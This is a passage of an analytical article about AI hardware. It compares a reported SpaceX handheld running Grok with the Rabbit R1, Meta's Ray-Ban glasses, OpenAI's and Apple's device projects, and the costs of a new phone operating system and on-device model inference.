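The Rabbit R1 was a bright orange handheld with a small touchscreen and a scroll wheel. It cost $199 and needed no subscription. Rabbit promoted its "Large Action Model", which SiliconANGLE describes as a system that could operate apps on a user's behalf. The owner would ask for a ride, and Rabbit's software would sign in to the owner's Uber account and book it. At launch this worked with only four services, and not reliably.

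Rabbit took about 100,000 orders for the R1, but only about 5,000 people were still using it five months later, according to The Next Web. The second figure depends on what counts as use, and might leave out someone who picked up the R1 once a month.

The Next Web blames both failures on customers having to carry a second gadget that did less than the phone they already had. The R1's record supports this. Its price, less than a third of the Pin's, helped it attract about ten times as many buyers, but most of them soon stopped using it.

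These failures are weaker evidence about a 2026 device than they seem, because AI models have improved greatly since 2024. A handheld running a current version of Grok would give much better answers than the Pin did, and could probably do much of what Rabbit promised. But Grok is also available as a phone app, so better models are not a reason to buy another device. eWeek argues that finding such a reason would be harder for SpaceX than building the prototype.

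### Smart glasses

The most successful AI gadgets so far are the Ray-Ban glasses that Meta makes with the eyewear company EssilorLuxottica. They take photos, play music, handle calls and answer questions about what the wearer is looking at. EssilorLuxottica says it sold more than seven million pairs of AI glasses in 2025, roughly 700 times the total number of Pins that Humane sold.

The glasses avoid the problem that made the Pin and the R1 fail. They work with the owner's phone instead of competing with it, and they can still be worn as sunglasses when the owner isn't using the AI.

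Even so, their growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026, according to KSL's *Ray-Ban maker's shares jump as strong eyewear sales temper AI glasses worries*, a Reuters story. EssilorLuxottica's revenue rose 9% to €7.49 billion, according to its *Chiffre d'affaires T3* (2026), but the growth came mainly from ordinary eyewear. Meta will also soon have a large competitor, since Google planned to launch glasses with its Gemini assistant by the end of 2026.

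Meta's success is weak evidence about the phone-shaped device in the Journal's story. People would have to carry it alongside their phone, as they did with the R1, or replace their phone with it.

### OpenAI's speaker and phone

OpenAI is the closest comparison with SpaceX, because ChatGPT also reaches most people through phones that other companies control. Unlike SpaceX, OpenAI has confirmed that it is developing hardware. In 2025 it announced that it was buying io, the hardware startup of Apple's former design chief Jony Ive, for $6.5 billion, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's mysterious ChatGPT device is a $300+ doughnut-shaped smart speaker* (2026). In January 2026 its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said it was on track to unveil its first device in the second half of the year, according to Sina's *OpenAI计划2026年下半年发布首款硬件产品* (2026), which cites Axios. OpenAI is not known to have unveiled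 a device by early December.

The details of OpenAI's device come from unnamed sources. *Jony Ive's First OpenAI Device Will Be Smart Speaker With Camera* (MacRumors, 2026) summarizes a February report by The Information that OpenAI was developing a speaker and a lamp and considering glasses. In July, Bloomberg's sources also described a speaker, a screenless one that people could move around the home. OpenAI planned to release it in 2027, according to *OpenAI's first hardware device sounds half-speaker, half-robot* (Horne, 2026). In August, *OpenAI's ring-shaped smart speaker will reportedly cost between $300 and $400* (Washenko, 2026) gave the reported price. The Information and Bloomberg have therefore each reported the speaker from their own sources, whereas only the Journal has done so for SpaceX's device.

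OpenAI is also reportedly developing a phone. Ofonagoro (2026) writes in *OpenAI’s Reported AI Phone* that it could be built around AI agents that carry out tasks across different services, much the same idea as Rabbit's. The first reports came in April, and by November the press had named an assembler, several component suppliers and a range of launch dates. Keverenge (2026) notes in *OpenAI's first smartphone could launch in 2027 with help from iPhone manufacturer* that Foxconn's subsidiary FIH Mobile had reportedly won the assembly order, but neither OpenAI nor Foxconn had confirmed it.

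Some of these details conflict. The analyst Ming-Chi Kuo had named Luxshare as the phone's exclusive manufacturer, but according to the November reports it would supply only components. The Next Web wrote in July that OpenAI was working with both Qualcomm and MediaTek and aiming for mass production in 2028, whereas Kuo described a custom MediaTek chip, with production possibly starting in the first half of 2027. The Next Web also links the phone to Sam Altman's promise of something "more peaceful" than an iPhone, while eWeek links a similar remark to the device OpenAI is developing with Ive.

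Still, stories about suppliers for OpenAI's planned phone appeared at least a year and a half before the late-2027 launch that Chinese media now expect. No similar story about a SpaceX device is known from the five months after the Journal's report, which is another sign that SpaceX was not close to manufacturing one.

A lawsuit has produced better evidence. On July 10 Apple sued OpenAI, io and two former Apple employees, accusing them of stealing trade secrets to speed up OpenAI's hardware work, according to Law360's *Apple Alleges OpenAI, Ex-Employees Took Trade Secrets*. OpenAI disputes this. In October a judge ordered OpenAI to hand over some documents early, according to Law360's *Apple Gets Expedited OpenAI Discovery In Trade Secret Case*. OpenAI then told the court that a former OpenAI employee had taken confidential files about an unreleased AI product to Apple, according to Law360's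 *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Worker Took Confidential Files To Apple*. The product may not be a device, but OpenAI has acknowledged in court that it exists. SpaceX has not had to answer questions in court about the device in the Journal's story.

### Apple's pendant and glasses

Apple reportedly worked on an AI pendant and then put it on hold. AppleInsider's *Apple's pendant project is on hold despite its AI push* (2026) suggests that the Apple Watch will probably take over its functions, and Chawake's *Apple reportedly put its AI pendant on hold* (2026) gives a similar explanation. Apple never announced the pendant, so the public knows about the project and its postponement only through leaks. SpaceX could likewise drop a prototype without the public hearing about it.

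Apple's smart glasses seem much further along. Bloomberg's Mark Gurman reported on November 15 that Apple planned to unveil them in June 2027 and start shipping by the end of that year, although software delays made both dates uncertain. The glasses will have no display and need a recent iPhone, according to Inquisitr's *Apple plans iPhone-tethered smart glasses for 2027, Bloomberg reports* (2026). MacRumors' *Apple's Smart Glasses Strategy Hinges on Siri and iPhone Apps* (2026) relays that the prototypes are slightly thinner than Meta's second-generation Ray-Bans.

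Gurman also gave the prototypes' code name, their operating system, the origin of their processor and the size of their charging connector. The Journal's story is less detailed, and Hall notes in *Musk denies SpaceX developing AI hardware product that’s ‘slimmer than an iPhone’* that it gave little beyond the basic specifications. The lack of detail doesn't make the story doubtful, because an investor at a SpaceX meeting might have seen a prototype for only a few minutes, while many Apple employees must have handled glasses that are a year from sale.

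| Device | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ray-Ban Meta glasses | On sale |
| Humane AI Pin | Shipped in 2024; Humane switched it off in February 2025 |
| Rabbit R1 | Shipped in 2024; few buyers still used it after five months |
| Google's Gemini glasses | Announced, with a launch due by the end of 2026 |
| OpenAI's first device | OpenAI has announced that it is making one; the speaker design and the price are only reported |
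| OpenAI's phone | Reported, for late 2027 or 2028 |
| Apple's glasses | Reported, for 2027 |
| Apple's pendant | Reported, and reportedly postponed |
| SpaceX's device | Reported by the Journal alone; Musk denies it |

### What a Snapdragon chip suggests

The chip in a prototype is a clue to how far along its maker is. A Snapdragon chip combines the processor, graphics and AI hardware, usually with a modem, and Qualcomm supplies the low-level software that Android needs to run on it. A company can therefore build a prototype around one quickly, but any competitor can buy the same chip.

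A custom chip, like the one Kuo expects in OpenAI's phone, takes years to design and makes sense only for a company that plans to sell millions of devices. Kuo estimated that OpenAI could ship 30 million phones across 2027 and 2028. The Snapdragon chip the Journal described therefore fits an early experiment better than a product close to launch.

### The trade-offs of a separate operating system

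A phone's operating system controls what an AI assistant can do. On an iPhone, Apple sets when an app may run in the background, use the microphone or read what is in other apps. Keverenge points out that with its own phone, OpenAI would have more control over these permissions and over how its AI gets information from cameras and other sensors. SpaceX would gain the same control for Grok and no longer need Apple's or Google's approval for what Grok says.

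SpaceX would also avoid their fees, but that is a weaker reason to build a device. Apple's standard commission has been 30% of a subscription in the first year and 15% after that. On a hypothetical $30 monthly subscription, this comes to $108 in the first year and $54 in each later year. If SpaceX lost $200 on each handset, it would need nearly three years of saved fees per subscriber to recover the loss. Customers can also subscribe on Grok's website, where Apple gets no commission.

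The main drawback of a new operating system is that it starts without the apps people use every day. Developers don't want to write apps for a system with few users, and few people want a phone without their banking, messaging and map apps. Microsoft never solved this problem with Windows Phone, and in 2015 it wrote off $7.6 billion on the phone business it had bought from Nokia.

A company can avoid part of the problem by modifying Android, whose basic code is free. Keverenge calls this a natural starting point for OpenAI, and Rabbit did it for the R1. The phrase "its own operating system", used in retellings of the Journal's story, could mean no more than a modified Android. But Google's app store, its maps and the background services that many Android apps rely on need a separate license from Google. Amazon's Fire Phone of 2014 ran a modified Android without them. Within months Amazon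 took a $170 million charge, mostly for unsold phones and commitments to suppliers, and dropped the phone the next year.

Apple's planned glasses avoid the problem because they will use apps already on the owner's iPhone. SpaceX has no phones in use that could provide apps for its device.

A device could also do without apps by using an AI agent, which could order dinner through a restaurant's website. Rabbit attempted this, and it is far more practical with the agents of 2026. However, companies can block agents or sue their makers. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in 2025 over an agent that shopped on Amazon's site. A SpaceX device that relied on agents would avoid Apple's rules but would still need thousands of other businesses to cooperate.

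### How much of Grok could run on a handset

Some arithmetic shows how much of the AI could have run on the device itself and how much would have needed a data center.

An AI model consists mostly of parameters, the numbers it learns in training. A small model might have 3 billion of them. Stored at 4 bits each, they take up 1.5 gigabytes (GB), which fits easily in a modern phone.

The model generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the chip has to read all the model's parameters from memory, so the maximum speed is the amount of data the chip can read per second divided by the model's size. Qualcomm's top phone chip in early 2026, the Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 5, can read about 85 GB per second (10.6 billion transfers of 8 bytes each). Dividing that by the model's 1.5 GB gives at most 57 tokens, or roughly 40 words, per second. The real speed would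 be lower, partly because the chip must also read stored data about the conversation so far, but still much faster than people read.

| Parameters | Memory needed at 4 bits each | Highest speed at 85 GB a second |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 1.5 GB | 57 tokens a second |
| 12 billion | 6 GB | 14 tokens a second |
| 1 trillion | 500 GB | One token every 6 seconds |

A model with a trillion parameters needs about 30 times the memory of a phone with 16 GB. Even with enough memory, the phone would take around 40 minutes to produce a 300-word answer.

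Many large models run faster by using only some of their parameters for each token. If a trillion-parameter model used 30 billion for each token, the chip could produce five or six tokens a second. But the next token may use a different set, so the device would still have to store all 500 GB. Grok-1, an early version of Grok whose parameters xAI published in 2024, has 314 billion of them and would take up 157 GB.

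A full-size Grok would therefore have to run on SpaceX's servers, with at most a small model on the device for simple requests or offline use. Musk's "edge node", which shares the work with a server, is similar. An ordinary Android phone can already use Grok on the servers through the app, and a good one can also run a small model. SpaceX could have built the reported prototype without a technical breakthrough, so the description is believable. For the same reason, a working demonstration would not have shown investors that SpaceX could do something its competitors couldn't.

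### From prototype to product

Companies build prototypes partly to find out which ideas to drop, so they prototype many more devices than they release. The table above probably makes the odds of release look better than they are, because it omits projects abandoned before anyone leaked them. Released devices can also fail, as Humane's and Rabbit's did. The reported device is therefore unlikely to become a successful product, even if the Journal's report is accurate.

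Other companies' devices can't show whether SpaceX built a prototype. OpenAI's and Apple's projects make it more plausible that SpaceX tried something similar, since it has many of the same reasons to want a device. But they would also have made a false story easier to invent, because by July 2026 readers of technology news knew roughly what to expect of an AI company's secret device.

The Journal's central claim was that SpaceX showed the device to investors. Startups routinely show investors prototypes because they have no sales yet. Humane, for example, raised more than $200 million before it shipped its first Pin. SpaceX had much less need of a prototype because it could show investors its rockets and a profitable internet business with millions of subscribers.
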